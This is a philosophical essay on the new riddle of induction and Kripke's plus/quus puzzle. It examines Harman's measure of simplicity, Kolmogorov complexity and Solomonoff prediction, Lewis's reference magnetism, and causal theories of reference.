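Hatef's classification helps to separate why we project a predicate from whether the projection is correct. He distinguishes entrenchment in language (Goodman's answer), in cognition (Quine's), and in the world, where a predicate corresponds to part of nature's structure. Language and cognition explain why we project "green". Both developed through contact with the world, as Hatef acknowledges, but neither guarantees that our inductions match the facts. A uniformity in the things themselves would make a projection correct. In one of Hatef's examples, Erwin Chargaff found that DNA contains equal amounts of certain components in nine types of organism and concluded that all DNA does. Nine types are enough to support that conclusion if DNA is uniform in that respect.

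Knowing which things are uniform is harder. The usual suggestion is to use science to find out, but scientists rely on induction and so already need projectible predicates. Hatef thinks philosophical arguments for the reality of scientific kinds can avoid this circularity, provided those arguments don't themselves depend on induction. Quine was less troubled by it, because he saw no need to solve the problem of induction before using science.

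The meaning of "green", unlike the color of the stone from 2101, depends on the people who use the word. If their shared sense of similarity groups the new stone with the old ones, that is plausibly part of what makes "green" the correct word for it. So Quine's answer may better support claims about which word is correct than claims about which prediction is true.

But an untrained sense of similarity isn't enough. It groups whales with fish, and people who learned more about whales took them out of that group. Quine himself described standards of similarity as moving away from this animal sense toward ones that scientific hypotheses determine. Theories of natural properties address whether some of those standards fit nature better than others.

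### Simplicity in use

Harman tries to make simplicity independent of notation altogether. His example is a set of four measurements in which X is 1, 3, 4 and 9, and Y is 2, 6, 8 and 18. Nearly everyone would conclude that Y = 2X. But the measurements also fit

Y = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9),

because the added product is zero at each of the four points. The formulas disagree at X = 7, where the first gives 14 and the second −130.

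The second formula is longer, but a new symbol can shorten it. If A # B stands for A × B + (B − 1)(B − 3)(B − 4)(B − 9), the two formulas become 2 × X and 2 # X, which have three symbols each. Harman argues that measuring simplicity in a language of thought instead of a public language wouldn't help, since a person could presumably introduce a mental symbol for # as well.

He proposes measuring simplicity by the number of "immediately obvious steps" a person needs to use a hypothesis. A step is immediately obvious if the person can recognize it as following without noticing anything in between. Whatever the notation, a person has to unpack the new symbol and do the multiplications to find 2 # 7, but can see at once that 2 × 7 is 14. Simplicity therefore varies with skill. A child who works out 4 × 7 by adding four sevens needs several steps, while an adult who knows the multiplication table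 needs one.

In the case of emeralds, which hypothesis the measure favors depends on the fact to be explained. "This emerald is green" follows immediately from "all emeralds are green", while Harman needs six lines to derive it from the grue hypothesis written out in full. But "this emerald is grue" follows from the grue hypothesis in one step. Harman chooses between the hypotheses by appealing to our interests. We want to know what is green or blue, and have no interest in what is grue or bleen, so the green hypothesis gets us to what we care about in fewer steps.

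Harman denies that this is wishful thinking, because a person's interests determine which question they ask without making one answer more welcome than another. But people interested in grue things would be equally entitled to the opposite conclusion. Harman also offers no independent proof that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He argues that they are easier to use and that people already rely on simplicity, and he sees no reason for them to stop.

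A practical defense of this kind works fairly well for some questions about words. If a community has never decided whether a red egg is a dax, ease of use is a good reason to adopt the red rule. It is a weaker reason to say that the workers meant the red rule all along, unless they found it easy too. Harman's measure may capture how easy they found it better than a count of symbols does, because it is about what people can do with a rule.

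What counts as simple still depends on the starting point. The steps that are obvious to a person depend on training and on the brain, and other systems could start from different steps. For example, multiplication can be defined from #, since A × B = (A # B) − (0 # B). A calculator with a circuit for # and none for × would find 2 # 7 in one operation but need three for 2 × 7. The choice of language is then a choice of machine. A theorem limits how much program length can differ between two general-purpose machines, but it doesn't limit differences in the number of steps.

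## Does Kolmogorov complexity remove the dependence on language?

The languages that compared "green" with "grue" had eight symbols each and no way to add a ninth. A general-purpose programming language doesn't have this limit, because a programmer who misses a word can define it once and then use it as often as she likes. Switching languages should therefore add no more to a program than the cost of some definitions. The invariance theorem makes this precise. A universal machine is a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable translation. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that

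|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on U. The machine that people choose for measuring complexity is their reference machine.

### The interpreter argument

Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, which is a fixed string of bits, i, that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on V. Then i followed by p is a program of |i| + K_V(x) bits that prints x on U. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |i|. In the same way, an interpreter j that runs U's programs on V gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |j|. The theorem follows if c is the length of the longer interpreter.

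The number c doesn't depend on x because the same interpreter works for every x. A Python interpreter, for example, is the same program whether the user wants ten digits or a billion. For long strings, the choice of machine therefore matters little. If c is 200 and the shortest program for a string on U has a million bits, the shortest program on the other machine differs in length by at most 0.02%.

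But c can be arbitrarily large for a badly matched pair of machines. Markus Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). Suppose s is the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. A second machine prints s when its program is "0". If the program starts with 1, the second machine runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal, and the complexity of s on it is one bit. An interpreter for it on the ordinary machine has to contain all million tosses.

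So it matters whether one chooses the machines or the string first. Someone who fixes two machines and then studies longer and longer strings can eventually ignore c. But for a given string, Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference between two later choices of machine "can be literally anything". People who disagree about a concept are choosing a machine later, since they already have the past use and the rival rules.

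### The odds on two rules

Suppose two rules f and g both fit all past use but disagree about a new case, as green and grue do, and let ΔK = K(f) − K(g). If each rule has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), the odds of f against g are 2^(−ΔK) to one. Past use can't change these odds because both rules fit it.

Suppose f is 20 bits shorter than g on machine U. Then ΔK is −20, and the odds in favor of f are 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one. On another machine V, f could be up to c bits longer than on U and g up to c bits shorter, so ΔK could rise by as much as 2c. If the interpreters in both directions are 200 bits long, the theorem allows ΔK to reach +380, which means odds of 2³⁸⁰ to one in favor of g. The theorem guarantees that f is still shorter than g on V only if f was more than 400 bits shorter on U.

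That is the worst case, but a reversal is possible with shorter interpreters. The program for plus had 9 bits and the program for quus 36. Suppose these are the shortest programs for the two functions on some universal machine. Following Müller, build a second machine that computes quus when its program is "0". If a program starts with "1", the second machine runs the rest as the first machine would. Quus now takes one bit and plus takes ten, so the odds are 512 to one in favor of quus. The first machine can run the second one's programs with an interpreter only a little longer than the definition of quus.

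The same recipe works for any rival rule, and the interpreter is always about as long as the rival. A ban on long interpreters would therefore exclude only machines with long rules built into them. If c is 200, any function that takes more than 409 bits on the first machine still needs a longer program than plus on the second, so an extension made up of thousands of arbitrary verdicts can't be the simplest on either machine. But the disputes about daxes, emeralds and sums are all between short rules.

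### What more data can do

Defenders of program length often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data come in. They base this reply on a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. His predictor forecasts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over every computable process that might be producing it, with more weight on simpler processes. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter 2007) gives each process ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)).

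Let μ be the process that actually produces the bits. Because μ has the weight 2^(−K(μ)) in the average, the predictor gives every sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. If each forecast costs the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual bit, the predictor's total cost is never more than K(μ) bits above that of someone who knew μ. In terms of squared error, this yields Solomonoff's bound

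Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where M_t and μ_t are the probabilities that the predictor and the true process give to a 1 at step t, E is the average over sequences that μ might produce, and the sum runs over all steps, without end. (Hutter states the bound for a different measure of distance, with ln 2 in place of ln 2 / 2.)

If K(μ) is 100 bits, the predictor's total squared error is at most 34.7. Suppose μ is also deterministic, so each bit is certain. Each time the predictor gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, its squared error is at least 0.25, so it can do this at most 138 times, however long the sequence is. On a machine where μ takes 200 more bits to describe, the limit is 415. For someone forecasting millions of bits, 277 extra mistakes may not matter much.

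But the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. The questions about 68 + 57 and the first red egg in the warehouse each require a single prediction, so a bound of 138 mistakes is compatible with getting both wrong.

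A related theorem shows that the forecasts of two predictors with different reference machines almost certainly converge as they see more of the same sequence, even for events far in the future. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts for the sake of argument that this gives the method some objectivity, but adds that it provides no reason to expect a green emerald rather than a grue one after any finite number of green emeralds. The theorem also does little to ensure agreement about objects of a new kind. Two predictors can agree that the next object will almost certainly be one of the eight familiar kinds and still disagree completely about the label a red egg would get if one arrived.

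Convergence also depends on feedback. Anyone who expects an emerald found in 2101 to be blue will learn they were wrong when they see its color. If the warehouse workers label the red egg, we can use their label to correct a predictor of what they say. But the label settles the correct extension of "dax" only if the workers can't be wrong about the egg, and whether they can be wrong is part of what the simplicity proposal was meant to explain.

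Sterkenburg questions more generally whether these theorems support simplicity at all. The proof of the bound works for any set of positive weights, with −log₂ of the weight on μ in place of K(μ). The predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable process, so a predictor that strongly favored quus over plus would have the same kind of guarantee. Hutter partly answers this by showing that no other prior with a short program of its own can improve on the bound from 2^(−K) by more than a constant. But that constant also depends on the reference machine, and he considers 100, "maybe even" 2³⁰, a reasonable size for a constant. Even 100 is much larger than the 27-bit difference between plus and quus.

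### The shortest program or all of them?

Some people think that the shortest program is the wrong thing to measure. A function usually has many programs. A program that draws a room, for example, has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, and each choice gives a different program for the same picture. The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes giving a function credit for all of its programs. Its complexity then becomes

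−log₂ Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every program p that computes the function. Two programs of 17 bits count as much as one of 16, and 256 programs count as much as a single program eight bits shorter.

The two measures can disagree about a new case. In the essay's example, one program of 4 bits predicts a 0 and three programs of 5 bits predict a 1. The shortest program favors 0, but the sum favors 1 by three to two, since the three longer programs have a total weight of 3/32 and the shorter one has a weight of 1/16. Solomonoff's predictor can be written as a sum over programs, so it would also favor 1.

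The change is small in the examples so far. Plus has two programs of minimal length, "+ x y" and "+ y x", which is worth one bit. Quus has four, worth two bits, because its two tests can also come in either order. Plus's lead over quus therefore falls from 27 bits to 26, if we ignore the longer programs. The three-way tie between "smooth cube", "red cube" and "red and smooth" remains, because the observer's language treats all four features alike.

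For finite strings, the two measures never differ by more than a constant that depends on the machine, as the essay later acknowledged. This is because when very many long programs output the same string, a shorter program can identify that string by how often it is output. The essay still favors the sum because physics involves many arbitrary conventions that all lead to the same predictions. Sterkenburg notes that for open-ended sequences, the corresponding measures don't quite agree even up to a constant. This result may be more relevant to concepts, since a concept has no last case.

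The match is also looser on machines that aren't universal. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports that predictions based on complexity were only 63% accurate in one test with finite-state transducers, simple machines with a fixed amount of memory. Some outputs were simple but rarely came up when the input was random. If people extend concepts with something less powerful than a universal machine, the rule with the shortest description could differ from the rule they are most likely to arrive at by more than the theory of universal machines suggests.

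### Nobody can compute it

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one could. Then a search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above some large number N. Writing down N takes only about log₂ N bits, so for a large enough N the whole search program is shorter than N bits. But it prints a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

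Trying every short program fails because some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. People can set a time limit and record the shortest program found within it. A higher limit can only improve the estimate, but in general nobody can know when it has reached the true value.

This doesn't refute the constitutive reading, since there can be facts that no method can find. But the reading has an odd consequence. If someone discovered an unexpectedly short program that agrees with every sum anyone has ever done but differs from addition for some very large numbers, then on this reading mathematicians would have to conclude that they had been wrong about what "+" means. They would more plausibly conclude that the program doesn't compute addition.

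A defender could measure length with a time limit instead, but Neth argues that this undermines the appeal to convergence. He relies on an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and making the next bit one to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better than chance on it. Every computable predictor therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence, which Solomonoff's predictor never does.

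Two computable approximations can have different blind spots of this kind, and then the convergence theorem no longer covers them. Neth cites Nielsen and Stewart (2018), who show that at least one of the two must then give nonzero probability to their moving toward complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. So a defender cannot have both guaranteed convergence and a method that someone can use. One could reply that the approximations are merely tools for reporting one's real, uncomputable probabilities, but Neth doubts that any person or physical machine could have such probabilities.

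Sterkenburg thinks that even the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is close to empty, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. He is replying partly to recent work in machine learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Solomonoff induction "arguably solved the century-old induction problem", and Mingard and colleagues compared it in 2025 with neural networks' bias toward simple functions. Sterkenburg finds the result about networks interesting, but he takes it to show a bias toward what is simple for one family of compression methods, rather than an approach to a universal standard.

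### Choosing a machine

The dependence on language would matter less if one universal machine were the correct choice. Hutter writes that natural universal machines have interpreters of reasonable size for one another. One could therefore choose a standard machine and accept another only if each can run the other's programs using a short interpreter.

Leike and Hutter tested this idea on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that chooses its actions using a prior like Solomonoff's. They constructed a reference machine that makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from a fixed policy. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small reward ε from it, and never finds out that departing would have been harmless. Running the standard machine's programs on this bad machine takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is about ten bits if ε is one in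 a thousand. An interpreter that runs the bad machine's programs on the standard machine needs to contain little more than the standard machine, the policy and ε, so it is short if those are simple. They conclude that requiring short interpreters only replaces the choice of a reference machine with the choice of a standard machine.

Another suggestion is to use a language so small that nobody could have hidden a deviant rule in it. In the computer scientist John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, programs consist only of variables, functions and applications of one function to another. An interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes a little over 200 bits. Nobody designed it with quus in mind, and it would be surprising if quus had a shorter program than plus. This gives some support to the evidential reading, because small languages that people designed for other purposes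 probably agree about many such pairs. But two candidate rules for "dax" can differ in length by only a few bits, so other very small languages could rank them differently. Calling one of these languages the smallest also requires a way to measure the size of a language.

Müller tried to measure how natural each machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it. In his example, the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the bad one, which needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary machine. He suggested that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. So he imagined starting with some universal machine and feeding it random bits, which can make it behave like another machine, then another. If this random walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, the frequencies would measure how natural the machines are.

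Müller proved that no stable frequencies exist for the set of all machines. The walk can drift along an endless series of machines, each very likely to turn into the next, and never come back. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus, since each imitates many slightly altered copies of itself. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but renaming the outputs of all the machines in such a set by a computable rule gives another set that works equally well.

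Goodman's predicates are related by a renaming of this kind. If the strings describe stones, the renaming could swap "green" and "blue" in every description of a stone that nobody observes before 2100. Each machine on which "green" is short then has a counterpart on which "grue" is equally short, and the two sets of machines imitate one another in the same way. Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would leave this ambiguity, though he doesn't prove this. His argument applies to methods that use only facts about how machines process strings. A method could escape it by also using information about the stones, such as which of them really resemble one another.

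## Can natural properties supply the right language?

Facts about the stones themselves might give a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" where program length alone can't. The American philosopher David Lewis held that some properties mark real similarities among things, whatever language anyone speaks. He also suggested that words tend to refer to these natural properties rather than to artificial rivals. If both ideas are right, natural properties supply a language for measuring the length of a rule. Lewis was replying to Hilary Putnam's argument that even a complete record of a word's use would leave its extension open.

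### Putnam's argument

Imagine a language for talking about three things: a dog called Fido, a cat called Tom, and the number 2. Fido is chasing Tom. The table gives two interpretations of the language.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Twisted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Fido" | Fido | the number 2 |
| "Tom" | Tom | Tom |
| "Two" | the number 2 | Fido |
| "is a dog" | true of Fido | true of the number 2 |
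| "chases" | true of Fido and Tom, in that order | true of the number 2 and Tom, in that order |

The twisted interpretation comes from a permutation, a rearrangement that sends each object to an object and never sends two to the same one. "Fido is a dog" and "Fido chases Tom" are true on both interpretations, and "Tom is a dog" is false on both. If P is the permutation and F is the ordinary extension of a predicate, the twisted extension is

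P(F) = { P(x) : x is in F },

and a is in F exactly when P(a) is in P(F). Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value. If we use the same permutation for every possible situation, sentences also keep their truth conditions. The number 2 is in the twisted extension of "dog" in just those situations in which Fido is a dog.

In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud separates this problem from Kripke's. Plus and quus give different truth conditions to sentences about numbers too large for anyone to add. But the twisted interpretation agrees with the ordinary one about every sentence in the language, so more use of the language could never count against it. Even if people settled every question of the form "Is this a dog?", the number 2 might still be in the extension of "dog".

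If a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some interpretation makes the whole theory true. Putnam concluded that if the correct interpretation is simply one that makes people's best scientific theory true, that theory can't be false. One might object that "dog" has to refer to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", since "causes" is as open to reinterpretation as "dog". Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, answers that even if people add a constraint to their theory, it can restrict reference because it is true, not because they accept it. Lewis was looking for a constraint of this kind.

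### A vocabulary from the world

If every set of things has a corresponding property, there are far too many properties to help us choose a language. Being grue and being a twisted "dog" both count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes Lewis's complaint: "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well." In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he therefore distinguished a small number of perfectly natural properties from the rest. He thought fundamental physics was the best guide to them, so mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are more or less natural, depending on how easily one can define them from the perfectly natural ones.

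The view now called reference magnetism uses this ranking to choose among interpretations. As Lewis put it in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's theory true and giving their words natural referents. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, makes the second part precise. He imagines a canonical language that has some logical words and otherwise only predicates for perfectly natural properties. The degree of naturalness of a property is the length of its shortest definition in that language, and he proposes adding up the lengths for all the words in the vocabulary. The correct interpretation I is then the one that minimizes

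misfit(I) + Σ ℓ(I(w)),

where I(w) is what the interpretation assigns to the word w, ℓ is the length of its shortest definition, and the sum runs over all words. This is the two-part code again, applied to a whole vocabulary. The formula needs an exchange rate between misfit and length, and Lewis didn't supply one. He told a correspondent that he had no "theory of simplicity of definitions" to offer, in a letter quoted in Schwarz's *Lewis on magnetism*.

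Lewis had met the dependence on language in his work on laws of nature. He thought that laws are the generalizations that follow from the theory of the world that best combines simplicity with information. But someone could introduce a predicate F that is true of things just when some enormous theory T holds, and then restate T as "something is F". (Harman's symbol # did the same for a formula.) Lewis's remedy was to compare theories only after translating them into the canonical language. Williams argues that magnetism follows from applying this remedy to theories of meaning. In 1975 Lewis already held that the correct account of what words mean is the best one by our usual standards, but he worried that those standards weren't objective. He thought the canonical language made simplicity objective.

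By this measure, green is more natural than grue. A definition of "green" in the vocabulary of physics would be long, since it has to describe how surfaces reflect light and probably how human eyes respond. But a definition of "grue" would presumably contain all of that, plus a definition of "blue" and a physical description of somebody observing something before 2100. People who grew up with "grue" can't reverse this ranking by appealing to their own vocabulary. Quus also needs an extra clause, so it is less natural than plus. The gap needn't be the 27 bits found earlier, but it no longer depends on who measures it. Naturalness also offers a candidate for the fact that Kripke's sceptic says is missing, namely that plus is the most natural function that fits the speaker's use of "+". The twisted "dog" is less natural than the ordinary one too, though Williams expects its definition to be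 only slightly longer.

The history of physics gives the view some independent support. Before the twentieth century, physicists used "mass" in a way that fitted two quantities equally well: rest mass, and rest mass plus kinetic energy. The philosopher Hartry Field concluded in 1973 that the old word was indeterminate between them. Williams points out that we usually say Newton was talking about mass all along, and that by "mass" we now mean rest mass. Physicists find rest mass more interesting because it doesn't depend on the observer's frame of reference. If rest mass is the more natural quantity, magnetism explains why we say Newton was talking about it. Another explanation is that we read the modern meaning of "mass" back into Newton's texts.

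### Logic and the choice of measure

So far the ranking covers only what predicates stand for, and Sud proves that this is not enough. His first result assumes that the language can't express some proposition. For example, a language without "knows" or similar words can't express that someone knows that grass is green. Let P be the property that a thing has just in case the inexpressible proposition is true. No predicate of the language expresses P. Suppose "there is" is interpreted so that it works as usual for every other property, but yields the proposition that monkeys fly when applied to P. Every sentence keeps its usual meaning, because no sentence of the language can apply "there is" to P. Every predicate also keeps its ordinary referent, so the naturalness of predicates can't count against this interpretation.

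Sud's second result shows that predicates are indeterminate too. This matters because one might not mind indeterminacy in "there is" if it never affects an inference. Sud takes a predicate that is true of nothing in any situation, such as "is not identical to itself", and assigns it a perfectly natural property that no actual thing could have and that the language can't describe. He then adjusts "or", "not" and "there is" so that they work as if this property were empty. Again all sentences keep their meanings, and the new referent is at least as natural as the old one.

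Sud concludes that anyone who accepts natural properties because of Putnam's argument should accept that logical meanings can be natural too, as the philosopher Ted Sider had already argued on other grounds. The length formula can be repaired in the same way. The twisted "there is" needs an exception clause, so its definition is longer than the ordinary one if the sum includes logical words and the canonical language starts from ordinary logic. But starting from ordinary logic needs a justification, which a list of natural properties doesn't provide.

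One can also ask why natural properties should attract reference at all. In *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, Williams (2010) compares Sensible Sandy, who uses Lewis's canonical language, with Crazy Cate, whose basic predicates stand for the permuted images of natural properties. On Cate's theory, "dog" might well refer to the number 2, yet she and Sandy agree about when every sentence is true. Following Field, Williams suggests that preferring Sandy's theory may at root be a convention, like driving on the right. A rule that drivers change sides at midday would be a worse convention, but still a convention. Sandy's theory is simpler than Cate's, but only if we measure simplicity in something like Sandy's language.

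Treating the choice as a convention is harmless as long as the rivals agree about whole sentences. But a canonical language with basic words for grue and quus would make "68 + 57 = 5" true and change the conditions under which a stone found in 2101 counts as green. These are the cases people argue about when they extend a concept, and here Lewis needs a real difference between his list of properties and the deviant one.

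### Shoes and string in the language of physics

Williams's main objection concerns the length of definitions of everyday things. He writes that he doesn't "really have a clue" how to define shoes, string or sealing wax in microphysical terms. If they have no finite definition, they have no degree of naturalness on this measure, and if they do have one, it may be so long that an artificial interpretation scores better than the ordinary one. Williams (2005) had already concluded that the proposal has "severe limitations", although he thought it followed from well-motivated ideas.

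Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, notes that any consistent theory comes out true on some interpretation in arithmetic, and he doubts that the referents would be especially unnatural. A standard construction in logic suggests why. If a program could list the theory's axioms, logicians can number its predicates and define all their arithmetical extensions with a single formula, changing only the predicate's number. The formula must contain a description of the theory, which may be long. But a definition of "shoe" in terms of particles could easily be longer, and then "shoe" would refer to a set of numbers.

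Schwarz responds by making the standard for fit stricter. The arithmetical interpretation makes the right sentences true but gives them the wrong truth conditions, since facts about numbers don't vary with the weather. People conventionally say "it's raining" when it is raining and not otherwise, and this rules out a reading about numbers before naturalness is considered. The stricter standard doesn't rule out the permuted interpretations, which preserve truth conditions, and it doesn't shorten the definition of "shoe".

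Williams considers two ways to bring the natural properties closer to ordinary life. One is to count properties from biology and geology as perfectly natural, on the grounds that they too figure in laws and causes. "Shoe" and most everyday verbs would still be hard to define. The other is to give up definitions and treat "more natural than" as basic, but then it is unclear how to rank whole interpretations. Suppose three interpretations are ranked from most to least natural on each of three words. The order is A, B, C for "rock", B, C, A for "tree", and C, A, B for "human". Then A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting words gives no winner. Adding up the lengths of definitions would settle the ranking, but this approach has no definitions to measure.

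His remaining option is parochial eligibility, which keeps the formula and measures length in a language closer to home, such as English. Shoes and string then cost one word each. Among the problems he lists are these:

- French speakers might apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". Since "green" is a single English word and the shifted color is not, the measure could wrongly assign green to "vert".
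- English has the word "mass", so the measure yields only that "mass" refers to mass. It can't predict which of the two quantities Newton meant.
- Creatures in a world made of very different stuff could presumably refer to things that English can't describe.
- English includes words such as "refers" and "true", so using all of it to explain reference would be circular.

Williams thinks a modified English could address several of these problems. He would remove the words about meaning and the terms that rest on confusions, and add a word for every color boundary similar to that of "green". The result would still be somewhat arbitrary, since French would serve as well as English, but he is willing to treat that as one more convention. Schwarz is also sympathetic to a measure relative to our own language, and thinks Lewis dismissed the idea too quickly.

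A parochial measure of simplicity supports only part of the simplicity proposal. It can explain why an English speaker should interpret a foreign word as "green" rather than "grue", but not what gives the English word "green" its extension. It therefore leaves unanswered the objection that "green" too has been used only finitely many times.

### Meanings that nobody knows

If naturalness helps to fix what words mean, people need some way to find out which properties are natural. Williams observes that, on Lewis's account, the referents of ancient Roman words depended partly on properties such as charge and charm, which no Roman knew about. One reply is that anyone who trusts science already has this problem. Scientists treat some predicates as projectible, revise the list as they learn more, and assume that this leads them roughly to the right ones. If natural properties are the projectible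 ones, magnetism doesn't require people to find out anything more. But a scientist can give some theories a higher prior probability than others without believing that properties themselves are ranked. Showing that a property is good for predictions also doesn't by itself show that a word refers to it.

The problem is worse when people know what they mean by a word. Schwarz imagines defining "poiu" as "either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration". The members of the administration alone form a far more natural class. If naturalness could outweigh fit here, "poiu" would have meant only them all along, without anyone knowing. Chalmers borrows a similar case from John Hawthorne, in which "Europe" refers to a neat rectangle because that region is simpler than the one on maps. Hardly anybody would accept that mapmakers have been wrong about Europe's borders for this reason. The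 constitutive reading therefore faces counterexamples even when the world supplies the language.

Chalmers thinks naturalness helps determine what words refer to, but mostly because speakers expect some words to pick out natural kinds. "Gold" refers to the element and not to the element together with fool's gold, and the element is the more natural of the two. But speakers who learn the chemistry judge for themselves that fool's gold isn't gold. They were already treating gold as a natural kind, so naturalness was part of what they associated with the word. They expect "mass" to refer to something natural, but expect this less of "weight" and hardly at all of "Canberra". A constraint that applied to all words regardless of what speakers expect wouldn't vary in this way. Schwarz similarly argues that if people discovered that whales had never been fish, it was because "fish" meant something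 like "member of the most natural class that contains these animals". "Bachelor" is different, since it makes no sense to suppose that a man might turn out not to be a bachelor because he lacks some hidden feature that typical bachelors have.

On this weaker view, a simple extension is correct when and because the users of a word want a simple kind. Chalmers leaves a small external role for naturalness when speakers' dispositions don't cover a case or are irrational, as with plus and quus. He adds that norms of reasoning might play that role instead.

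Lewis may not have held the strong view. Schwarz argues that he defended it only on Putnam's terms, and that Lewis's own theory started from beliefs and conventions, with naturalness mainly helping to determine what people believe and want. Both of the papers from the 1980s contain a caveat to that effect. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, citing letters in which Lewis relied on natural properties to answer Putnam. Schwarz finds the letters compatible with his reading, but he concedes that a footnote in a later paper, where Lewis wrote that the more eligible referent "wins by default", is hard to explain. Sud is persuaded by Schwarz and refers readers to Brian Weatherson for more on the role naturalness did play. The philosophical arguments for and against magnetism don't depend on whether Lewis held the strong view.

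### From reference to truth

If magnetism is correct, simplicity is evidence about more than meaning. Two communities that use "wrong" by different standards seem to disagree rather than talk past each other, which is puzzling if each community's use determines what its word means. Some philosophers have used magnetism to explain this disagreement. If one moral property is much more natural than its neighbors, both communities' words may refer to it.

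But then anyone trying to find out what is wrong should expect a fairly simple answer, because "wrong" refers to a property with a short definition. This favors theories with a single principle, such as utilitarianism, over those that list several independent duties. Nobody could show that simpler hypotheses about emeralds are more often true, but here there is a reason to expect simplicity, because "wrong" refers to the property it does partly because that property is simple. Someone who is confident that there are several basic duties can instead conclude that reference isn't magnetic.

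### Chairs and harm

The canonical language can favor the wrong rule for a word like "chair", which is far removed from physics. Suppose people have sat only on ordinary wooden chairs, and two rules fit their use of the word: "a rigid object with a level surface 40 to 50 centimeters above the floor" and "a thing made for one person to sit on". Lengths have short definitions in physics, but a definition of what somebody made a thing for has to describe people and their intentions. The rule about height is therefore much shorter, and it excludes the first beanbag chair. By Chalmers's test this is the wrong answer, since people who know all about beanbag chairs generally call them chairs.

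The same way of counting bits could favor a definition of "harm" that conflicts with past use. Suppose, with invented figures, that defining "damage to someone's body" in physical terms takes a million bits and defining "a setback to someone's interests" takes three million. Suppose also that people have applied "harm" to 10,000 cases of fraud and slander that caused no bodily injury. If listing each exception takes 50 bits, the bodily definition and all its exceptions take 1.5 million bits, half as many as the other definition. Choosing the shorter total would then mean saying that "harm" means bodily damage and that people were mistaken in all 10,000 cases.

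A defender could reply that "interest", "promise", "insult" and many other words also need a description of people's minds. If the vocabulary includes that description once for all of them, adding "harm" may take only a few more bits, and the rule about interests is easily the simplest. But then the number of bits "harm" adds depends mainly on which other words people already have. This is close to measuring its length in everyday language, and a community with different everyday words could get a different answer about what harms people.

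## Is reference fixed by causal history instead?

The accounts so far depend on finding the rule that best fits what people have said about a set of cases. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued that this approach is wrong for many words. In their view, what "gold" applies to depends on which stuff people were dealing with when they introduced the word and passed it on, even if nobody at the time could have described that stuff correctly.

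Names are the easiest case. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. A woman who picked up the name "Feynman" in a market, and knows only that he is a famous physicist, still refers to Richard Feynman because a chain of speakers connects her to him. Kripke adds that each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she got it from, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

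The main evidence for this picture is that people are often ignorant or mistaken about the things they talk about, as Raatikainen (2023) emphasizes in *On the Alleged Incompatibility between Wittgenstein and Kripke*. Someone's only belief about Einstein may be that he invented the atomic bomb. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, this person would be talking about somebody else, or about nobody. But he is talking about Einstein and has a false belief about him.

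The account is similar for kinds of stuff. Somebody introduces "gold" for the substance that a sample of items is made of, and the word then applies to everything made of the same substance, whatever it looks like. For Putnam, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around here, and it may take centuries of research to find out what counts as the same. Individual speakers can use such words without being able to tell which things those words apply to. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could.

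### Twin Earth and fool's gold

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long, complicated formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam holds that their words nevertheless had different extensions, H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

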